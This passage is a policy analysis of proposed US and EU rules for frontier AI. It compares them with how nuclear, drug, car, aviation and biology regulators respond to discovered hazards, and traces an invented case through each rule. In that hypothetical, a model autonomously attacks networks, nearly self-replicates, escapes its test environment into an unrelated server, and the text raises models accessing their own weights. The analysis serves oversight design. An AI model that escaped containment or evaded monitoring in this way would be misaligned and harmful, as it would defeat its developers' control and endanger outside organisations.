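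Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective than a federal floor. A state might, for example, give developers 24 hours to report an incident but count only incidents that injured someone. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its definition would be narrower. The simplest solution would be to compare the laws duty by duty. A developer could then comply with both by reporting every incident the federal law covers, and reporting those that injured someone within 24 hours.

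The argument has focused on disclosure, audits and reporting, but the original bill may leave states more room to legislate than either side suggests. A state law requiring safeguards once a developer has found a dangerous capability would not obviously fall into any of the three areas, and neither would a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the one New York passed and then repealed. Developers would probably argue in court that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole. The sponsors should state their intention plainly; otherwise, the strongest state laws would face years of litigation.

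The bill would also let state attorneys general sue developers that broke the federal rules and opt in to receive incident and evaluation reports. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a 30-day breach could cost a developer $30 million. California's law also allows $1 million per violation but doesn't specify that each day counts separately.

### Prospects in the new Congress

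Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lieu will chair the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest position in the House. He wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in December, before the new members arrive, but the bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

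The FRONTIER Act has the broadest visible support. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, but Trahan's rewrite makes that timetable unlikely. If she proceeds without him, she could gain support from Democrats who dislike the limits on state law but lose the Republicans who gave the bill its best chance of becoming law.

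She would probably need some of those Republicans. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would be four short. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's executive order in June explicitly avoided mandatory licensing, which makes the pre-release reviews in the American AI Security Act and the Charter Act especially hard to enact. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

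Incident reports, audits and a limited emergency power seem most likely to win support from both parties, since they appear in several of the proposals and at least one large developer has asked for all three. A duty to add safeguards after discovering a dangerous capability has fewer supporters. It may have the best chance of passing as an amendment to a bill that is already moving. Adding it to the FRONTIER Act, for example, would take little more than a sentence requiring developers to carry out their evaluator's recommendations by a fixed date or stop using the model until they had.

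## How other dangerous technologies handle a discovered hazard

American regulators have spent decades working out what a company must do when it learns that its reactor, medicine, car or aircraft is dangerous. Some of their procedures would work for AI with few changes, but others depend on measuring the hazard or recalling the product, which is much harder with a frontier model. Biology is a useful fifth case because scientists stopped some of their work before it had hurt anyone.

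### Nuclear reactors

The licence for a nuclear power plant comes with technical specifications, which are operating limits based on the plant's safety analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that if the analysis assumes reactor coolant pressure never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications make that figure a limit.

The US regulation *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) treats physical limits and equipment failures at nuclear reactors differently. Safety limits apply to quantities such as pressure and protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigate the cause, and get the NRC's authorisation before restarting. Automatic devices must act before the reactor reaches the limit. Similarly, an AI developer should respond before a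 model reaches a capability threshold.

A limiting condition for operation specifies the minimum equipment that must be working. Plants have backup equipment so that one failure does not cause an accident, and the NRC generally requires all the backups to work. If one fails, the operator must shut down or follow the remedy that the specifications allow. The regulation leaves the deadlines to each plant's specifications. For example, the NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation* requires the operator to start shutting down immediately and have the reactor cold within a further 36 hours, unless corrective measures make it permissible to keep running. Any extra time for repairs starts when the failure is discovered.

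These rules can keep a plant shut for years even if no accident has occurred. In September 1997 the operator of the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan shut down both reactors after an NRC inspection raised doubts about whether their emergency cooling would work. Neither restarted until 2000.

However, shutting down is not always the safest response. The NRC's *Issue 59* compares the risk of a forced shutdown with the risk of continuing to operate while some safety equipment is out of order. One risk is losing feedwater, which replaces the water a reactor turns into steam. In the data the NRC used, this happened 39 times in 66 plant-years, so the chance of it happening during three more days of operation would be about 0.5 per cent. If a shutdown were more likely than that to interrupt the feedwater, it could be safer to keep the reactor running for the three days while the equipment is repaired.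 An AI developer would face a similar choice if it were deciding whether to switch off a model that monitors its other agents.

The equipment rule suits AI better than the pressure limit. No gauge shows a model's cyber capability, but a developer can tell whether its monitoring is running and its network restrictions work. A law could, for example, require the developer to stop the affected agents if it couldn't restore failed monitoring within four hours. This duty would apply even if nobody agreed on how capable the model was.

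### Medicines

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it can normally begin 30 days later if the agency does not object. The FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. A hold can be complete or partial, so the FDA can stop one risky study while others continue.

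Under 21 CFR 312.42, the FDA can put a trial on hold if it exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. A company therefore gains nothing by leaving out a test. An AI rule that applies only to proven capabilities, however, gives developers a reason not to look for them.

The FDA must explain a hold in writing within 30 days of imposing it. Once the company has answered every issue the agency raised, the FDA has 30 days to reply, a deadline Congress added in 1997. The company may resume only when the FDA says it can, so the hold continues if the agency does not reply. A new trial, by contrast, may go ahead if the agency does not respond. The American AI Security Act would adopt only this more lenient default.

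In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused trials of its COVID-19 vaccine worldwide after a British volunteer developed an unexplained neurological illness. The British trial resumed within a week, but the FDA did not let the American one restart until 23 October. Expert regulators in both countries were looking at the same vaccine, so the difference suggests that good data and experienced staff still leave considerable room for judgement. A law on AI holds should therefore require written reasons for decisions, not assume that a precise enough test will settle every case.

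The FDA first put its procedure for holds into regulations in 1987, about 25 years after Congress tightened the law on drug testing. According to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, several commenters on the proposal supported a written procedure, but others objected to the agency's criteria and methods.

### Cars

A carmaker has to report its own safety defects. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* (49 U.S.C. 30118), the duty begins when the company learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it affects safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) then gives the company five working days to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The report must include a dated history of the warranty claims and other evidence behind the decision. If the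 company does not act, the government can investigate, hear the company's arguments and order a recall.

The company must also notify owners and repair the cars for free, replace them or refund the price. Under the U.S. Code, dealers can't deliver affected new cars until they are fixed, and rental companies have 24 to 48 hours to stop renting theirs out. If no repair exists yet, a rental company can keep renting out a car after making a temporary change that removes the danger. An AI developer could similarly switch off one feature while it worked on a lasting fix. However, private owners can generally keep driving, and some never bring their cars in.

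In 1971 the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days to report instead of five because its computers could not produce all the figures in time. Carter (1971), in *FMVSR Interpretation*, refused on NHTSA's behalf because a company could report on time and send the missing details later. The same approach would work well for AI, since a developer that finds a dangerous capability may need weeks to understand it but can tell the regulator within days that it has found something.

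The rule's weakness is that a company can delay the deadline by delaying its decision. General Motors (GM) did not report a faulty ignition switch until February 2014. The switch could turn off the engine while the car was moving and prevent the airbags from inflating, and PBS linked it to 13 deaths. PBS gives conflicting dates for when GM first knew of the problem, but even the later one, November 2009, was more than four years before GM reported it.

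In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, GM admitted missing the five-day deadline and agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum, or roughly $16 for each of the 2,190,934 cars. Without the cap, the penalty of $7,000 per vehicle would have totaled about $15 billion. The Department of Transportation asked Congress to raise the cap to $300 million. California's limit of $1 million per violation for AI developers has the same weakness.

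The order also barred GM from delaying a recall decision on the grounds that it had not yet found a defect's exact cause or a remedy. AI developers need this rule even more than carmakers do, because they often can't explain why a model behaved as it did. Their deadline should be counted from when they have enough evidence for a reasonable developer to suspect a dangerous capability, even if no committee has met to decide.

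Recall law already applies to AI that drives cars. On 18 May 2026, seven driverless Waymo cars entered freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began resuming freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Waymo therefore introduced the most useful protection, the freeway restriction, voluntarily and 20 days before the decision that started the legal deadline.

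Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in April, after its cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix. It lifted that restriction after improving how the cars responded to closures, but the May incidents suggest that the improvement was too narrow. An AI developer could make the same mistake by blocking one jailbreak and leaving the underlying weakness in place. In May, Waymo set a better condition for resuming, which was to identify and address the root causes.

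A separate recall that spring began after a Waymo car drove into a flooded road on 20 April. Waymo restricted operations in similar conditions the same day, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This was a temporary fix, and NHTSA (2026) still required an amended report describing the permanent remedy. Waymo could act this quickly because it owned all the affected cars and controlled their software. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has the same advantage, but one that has published the weights is in a worse position than GM, which could at least write to the owners.

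### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft or part and considers the condition likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive specifies the required inspections, repairs or operating limits, and when operators must comply. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives*, an operator that has not complied commits a new violation with every flight. Operators can propose a different fix but need the FAA's approval to use it.

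A directive would be a good way to deal with a jailbreak that works on several models. The US order of June 2026 covered only Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whereas a directive could have covered every model with the same weakness and let each developer propose its own remedy. The wording would have to change, though, because models from different companies can have the same flaw but different designs.

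The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the first response is too weak. After a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, the agency issued a directive for all 737 MAX aircraft that mainly changed the instructions for pilots and left the planes in service. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. Dozens of countries grounded the aircraft while the FAA was still defending the plane's safety, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

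On 13 March, after new evidence of similarities between the two crashes, the FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) immediately stopped American airlines from flying the MAX. The agency had grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery fires that killed no one, but it grounded the MAX only after two fatal crashes, which shows that a regulator with the power to stop a product may not use it in time.

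The FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months. Boeing developed new flight-control software, and the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that operators had to make the required corrections before flying again. Airlines also had to train their pilots and service their parked aircraft. The FAA had to approve each American airline's revised training, and it kept the authority to certify every MAX built during the grounding. Regulators in other countries also reviewed the new design. An AI regulator could likewise lift a general ban but still check each developer's monitoring and staff training before that developer resumed work.

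The FAA had its own engineers, but it had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees, and its staff did not fully understand the system involved in both crashes. An AI agency that relied on developers' own tests could easily end up in the same position.

### Biology

In July 1974, a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that researchers might create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics. The request had no legal force and the research had harmed nobody, but scientists appear to have complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work with containment matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH)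 turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976, and laboratories had to follow them to keep NIH funding.

This example is encouraging because a whole field paused over a danger it could not yet measure. But the scientists were mostly academics who depended on public grants and could work on something else for a few months. Frontier AI companies have private money and competitors who would take their customers if they paused, so a request from respected researchers is much less likely to stop them.

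Laboratories use four biosafety levels, which specify equipment, working practices and building standards. Level 1 covers organisms that do not normally cause disease in healthy adults. Level 4 covers agents such as the Ebola virus and requires full-body protective suits or sealed cabinets. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on these. The comparison works less well before training, because a biologist usually knows which organism is in a sample before opening it, while a developer must predict what a new model will be able to do.

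Research that deliberately changes a pathogen is a closer parallel, since the result may be more dangerous than the original organism. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for research on enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. In May 2024 it issued a broader policy that was due to take effect a year later.

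On 5 May 2025, one day before that date, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the replacement was ready. He also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the earlier policies had largely not covered. Half a century after Asilomar, the government was still revising the rules for changing a pathogen, although the four levels for handling known pathogens had been fairly stable since the 1980s. AI developers' situation is nearly always closer to changing a pathogen than to handling a known one.

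### The Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories

The US Department of Energy, which owns nuclear laboratories and weapons plants, provides the clearest case of safeguards fixed by hazard level. It sorts most of its nuclear facilities into three categories by how far an accident could cause serious harm: beyond the site boundary (category 1), elsewhere on the site (category 2), or only in the immediate area (category 3). Staff usually find the category by comparing the amount of each radioactive material with published thresholds. They don't count on safety systems that might fail, just as testers of an AI model should turn its safeguards off.

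Facilities in all three categories need a safety analysis and controls that the department has approved, and the work must be more detailed where the hazards are greater. Under the department's safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830, a contractor that discovers a possible error in the analysis must put the facility in a safe condition and notify the department. It must then evaluate the problem and submit the results before lifting any restrictions. The contractor's situation is very close to OpenAI's after its "cannot rule out" finding on Astra, except that the contractor is required to act.

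The November 2026 proposal for AI hazard levels borrows from these categories. The department can weigh plutonium, and two facilities with the same amount in the same form pose a similar hazard. But an AI developer could not look up its model's level in a table like this, because training compute is only a proxy for the model's abilities.

### What carries over to AI

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues have also drawn on older industries, citing aviation and medical devices as fields where companies have to make a safety case. The comparisons are strongest for procedure. Deadlines, interim restrictions, written reasons and conditions for resuming do not depend on the physics of the hazard. They are weaker on measurement, recall and expertise:

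| | Can anyone measure the hazard? | Can the company stop or recover the product? | Does the regulator have its own experts? | How long did the rule take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactors** | Yes, with instruments and equipment checks | Yes, but the fuel still needs cooling | Yes, including inspectors based at plants | 1968 for the basic rule; 1995 for criteria on which items need limits |
| **Medicines** | Partly, through staged trials | Yes, except for doses already taken | Yes | About 25 years from the 1962 law to a written hold procedure |
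| **Cars** | Usually, from crashes, complaints and repairs | Slowly, and never completely | Yes, but it depends heavily on companies' reports | Eight years from the 1966 safety law to the duty to provide a free remedy |
| **Aircraft** | Usually, from inspections and investigations | Yes, by grounding them | Yes, but companies do much of the certification | The main trigger dates from at least 1964 |
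| **Biology** | Roughly, for known organisms | No, once an organism spreads | Partly; local committees do much of the review | Two years from the 1974 pause to the first guidelines |
| **Energy Department facilities** | Yes, by the amount of material | Yes, they stay in one place | Yes | A technical standard in 1992 and a binding rule in 2001 |
| **Frontier AI** | Partly, with tests that soon go out of date | Only if nobody else has the weights | A few, at a small federal testing centre | Company policies since 2023; no federal duty yet |

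The car and aircraft rules also rely heavily on learning from failure. NHTSA can compare thousands of warranty claims, and air accident investigators can examine wreckage, because each failure harms a limited number of people and leaves evidence. Regulators can reasonably find a bad ignition switch this way, but they should not wait for a failure to learn that a model can help design a pandemic virus. For the worst dangers, AI law should follow the FDA and treat missing evidence as a reason to stop.

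Most of these rules took many years to develop, but AI rules need not take as long. The slow part was usually deciding which limits and tests to use, whereas Congress could immediately adopt a five-day reporting deadline or a 30-day limit on the regulator's reply. The biology guidelines took only two years, partly because scientists started with rough containment levels and relaxed them as evidence accumulated. Starting with rough AI safeguards and relaxing them is easier than tightening weak ones after companies have built their products around them.

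The biggest practical difference may be how quickly the product changes. Boeing still wanted to sell the MAX after it had been grounded for 20 months, whereas an AI company would probably have replaced its model several times by then. An order that named only one model could become irrelevant within weeks, even if the next model had the same fault. An FAA directive applies to an aircraft even if the affected part has been modified, and the operator must show that the change removed the danger or get approval for another remedy. An AI order should likewise apply to each new version until the developer has shown that the hazard is gone.

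## One discovery traced through the different rules

Applying these rules to one invented case makes their differences easier to see. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to release a new model in three weeks. In testing, the model completes an attack on a simulated company network without human help in 4 of 10 runs. It also completes most subtasks of autonomous replication but has never completed the whole sequence. The company's misuse filters are ready, but its protection of the model's weights would stop an amateur but not a criminal gang. Several hundred employees already use the model in their work, and it has harmed nobody.

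Some outcomes depend on further details, so assume that the company trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, operates in California, sells in the European Union and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Over the past three years, it has earned $4 billion and spent $6 billion on AI. Assume also that the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's AEGIS draft are all in force as written.

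Four successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Even at 12 per cent, an attacker who ran the model ten times would have about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the company can't reasonably dismiss the result.

### What each rule would require

The first row of the table assumes a company framework similar to the more complete published ones. That framework has a cyber threshold for automated attacks on reasonably well-defended networks, requires filters and security for the model weights before release, and has no binding threshold for replication. The last row uses the November 2026 proposal for federal hazard levels. "Unclear" means the text gives no clear answer on that point.

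| Rule | Does the finding set off a duty to act? | Who must hear of it, and when? | May staff keep using the model? | May the company release it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical company framework** | Yes for the attack, if the company decides that the model crossed its threshold; no for replication | Nobody outside the company | **Unclear** | No, until the weights are secure | The company |
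| **SB 53** | Only as the framework promises | California, in the next summary of internal risks, normally every three months; the public, by release | Yes, unless the framework forbids it | Yes, unless the framework forbids it | The company |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Yes | The AI Office, before release | Only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Only if the company finds the risk acceptable | The company; the Commission can intervene in the European market |
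| **FRONTIER Act** | As the framework promises; **unclear** whether the emergency power applies | The Commerce Department, in the next summary of internal risks, normally every three months; the public, by release | Yes, unless the framework or an emergency order forbids it | Yes, unless the framework or an emergency order forbids it | The company, unless the Secretary of Commerce intervenes |
| **AEGIS draft** | **Unclear** | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours, if an outside evaluator finds an imminent risk | Yes, unless a judge forbids it | Yes, unless a judge forbids it | The company, unless the department persuades a federal judge |
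| **Kill Switch Act** | No | Nobody | Yes | Yes | The company |
| **State-set hazard levels** | Probably, depending on the levels | Federal examiners inside the company, who could see the result immediately | **Unclear** | **Unclear** | Agencies set the levels; **unclear** who could stop a release |

The company's own framework has the firmest rule on release, but the company could avoid it by deciding that its simulated network was not "reasonably" defended, perhaps because no security team was watching it. The framework also does little about the most immediate danger, theft of the weights before release.

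SB 53 would make the company keep its promise to delay, but the company could avoid the delay by raising its threshold before the release and explaining the change afterward. The FRONTIER Act also allows 30 days to explain a change, although federal minimum requirements could limit which changes the company could make.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* raises the question of whether regulators can keep pace with models that change monthly. In this case they probably could not. If the company had sent California its last summary of internal risks the day before the test, the next one might arrive about ten weeks after the release. The state would first learn of the finding from the public report on release day, and only if the company described it clearly. Brookings also raises the possibility that these reports will become boilerplate.

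Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have considerable power over the model. The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives defines catastrophic risk to cover the "storage" of a model as well as its development and use, so badly protected weights could be part of the danger. The Secretary could also make an order depend on specified security measures, for instance by banning internal use until the company had secured the weights. However, the Secretary might not know there was a reason to act, because the company is too small to need a licensed evaluator and has had no incident to report.

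A larger company would have an evaluator, but the evaluator's report and the company's response to the government could take 28 days in total, a week longer than the time left before the release.

The AEGIS draft does better than the FRONTIER Act on one point. If it keeps the size thresholds from Anthropic's June framework, this company would need an outside evaluator. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that the draft has evaluators work on a continuing basis and gives them better access to information. They might therefore see the result before the release. But the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who can certify themselves (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*), so a company in a hurry could choose a lenient one.

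A judge would probably not stop the release under the AEGIS draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the aim is to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" (quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The invented model fits that description well. But the draft also requires the danger to be imminent, and the department would have no evidence that anyone was planning an attack.

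The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. Hashim reports that the judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, so these outcomes could change. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the announced revision concerns the wording on state laws, which Anthropic called "not precise enough". That revision would not by itself make a dangerous model easier to block.

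The Kill Switch Act does not apply, because nothing has gone wrong outside a test. Under the hazard-level proposal, federal examiners could know about the problem on the first day, but it gives them no power to stop the release. The proposal could produce the best outcome in the table if the agencies required strong weight security for a model that can attack networks unaided and Congress added a hold for models that lacked it.

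### If the model escapes a test

Suppose that during another cyber test the model gets out of its test environment and enters an unrelated organisation's server, but still harms nobody.

Reporting requirements change most under the FRONTIER Act. The company would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, because the bill counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident. The bill's exception for evaluations covers only deception that testers deliberately provoke, so it would not excuse this escape. The bill does not define "loss of control", and a company might argue that it regained control within minutes, but entering a stranger's server would be hard to describe as anything but a loss of control. The report would give the Secretary enough information to consider an emergency order.

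Under the EU Code, the company's deadline would change from the release date to five days if the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. The escape would also make it harder for the company to justify judging the risk acceptable. Under the AEGIS draft, the company would have to report a major safety incident to the Commerce Department. Hashim says the draft includes ways to handle containment failures, but the department still couldn't block the model without showing a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

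SB 53's answer would probably stay the same, because nobody was injured, unless the escape met the law's narrow exception for deception.

The Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario, but it might not apply either because it excludes structured testing. That exclusion would not apply if the model obtained its weights while helping an employee with ordinary work. Even then, the bill might not cover the model because the company does not yet offer it to customers. The same event three weeks later would be much easier to treat as an incident.

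A typical company framework has no incident trigger, so the escape would not formally change what it requires. Under the hazard-level proposal, agencies would test their levels against real incidents and might then raise this model's level, but the proposal would still not specify a hold. None of the seven rules would automatically stop employees from using the model the morning after it escaped.

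### If a competitor releases an equal model

Now suppose the original model has not escaped, but a competitor releases one that performs equally well on the same tests. The framework could now allow the release it had prohibited, if it has a competitor clause or its test is whether the model "uniquely" enables harm. The result under SB 53 would then change too, because it depends on the framework. Under the EU Code, the company could try to argue that its own model now adds an acceptable amount of risk.

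The FRONTIER Act does not let a developer disregard dangerous information merely because another foundation model provides it. But elsewhere in the same definition, help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available". A company could argue that the help is publicly available because anyone can now get it from the competitor. This argument would not excuse the attacks in the invented case, because the model carries them out unaided and the bill covers such attacks separately. It might excuse a model that guides a human attacker through the same steps. The sponsors could fix this by adding to the cyber weapon provision that help from other foundation models does not count as publicly available.

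Under the AEGIS draft, the Commerce Department would find it harder to persuade a judge, because blocking the model would still harm the company and its customers while attackers could use the competitor's model instead. The results would not change under the Kill Switch Act, or under a hazard-level rule based on each model's own capabilities.

It is reasonable to consider a competitor's release when setting safeguards against misuse by customers, since the company's model may add little to what attackers can already do. The release is not a good reason to relax the other safeguards. The company's model could still escape from its computers, and stolen weights would be more useful to a criminal than filtered access to the competitor's model. A rule that allows for competition should therefore relax only the safeguards against customer misuse, if any.

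### If the weights are already public

Finally, suppose that the company had put the weights online a week before it ran these tests. Whether it may release the model would no longer matter, and the filters it had ready in the original case would cover only use through the company's own service. The company could not satisfy a framework that required it to secure the weights, however much it spent.

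The government's powers would still exist but would achieve much less. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the company, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them to continue the restricted activity. It would not bind someone working alone who had downloaded the weights. The bill extends an order to modified versions of the model, but the order would still not bind independent users. The European Commission could ask the company to withdraw the model, and under the AEGIS draft an American judge could order the company to stop offering it, but neither step would remove the copies already downloaded.

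Even if there were an incident, the Kill Switch Act might not apply. It covers companies that offer a system through a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", which may not include a download. Homeland Security could settle this by regulation, because it would have to consider how companies make weights available when it updated the definitions. But a regulation could not give the company a way to shut down other people's copies. The hazard-level proposal does not cover published weights.

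The most useful duties would have applied before the weights were published. If a company offered a model through its own service and then decided to publish the weights, the FRONTIER Act would treat the release as a substantial modification. The company would have to publish the results of its risk assessment no later than the weights, which is too late for anyone else to object.

### Questions for judging a rule

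Each of these questions comes from a gap in at least one of the seven rules:

- **Can a test result set off the duty before anyone is hurt?** The Kill Switch Act required nothing in the original case, and the AEGIS draft probably would not have stopped the release.
- **Will someone outside the company know before the release?** The company had three weeks, while California and the Commerce Department might have waited three months for a summary of internal risks.
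- **Does the person who can stop the model receive that information?** The Secretary of Commerce had the power but might not have known about the finding. The federal examiners could have known but had no clear power.
- **What happens if only one safeguard is missing?** The filters were ready, but the weights were exposed even before release. A rule should say what the company must stop and how soon it must fix the problem.
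- **Does the rule cover employees' use of the model?** In most cases staff could continue unless the company, an official or a judge decided otherwise, even after an escape.
- **Can the company change the threshold after seeing the result?** SB 53 would let it release the model before explaining the change.
- **Does an escape from a test count as an incident?** The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours, while the Kill Switch Act might not apply.
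- **Can a competitor's release weaken the duty?** It might allow the company to release the model, although the risks of escape and theft would remain.
- **Must the company finish testing before it publishes the weights?** Once strangers had copies, none of the seven rules could get them back.
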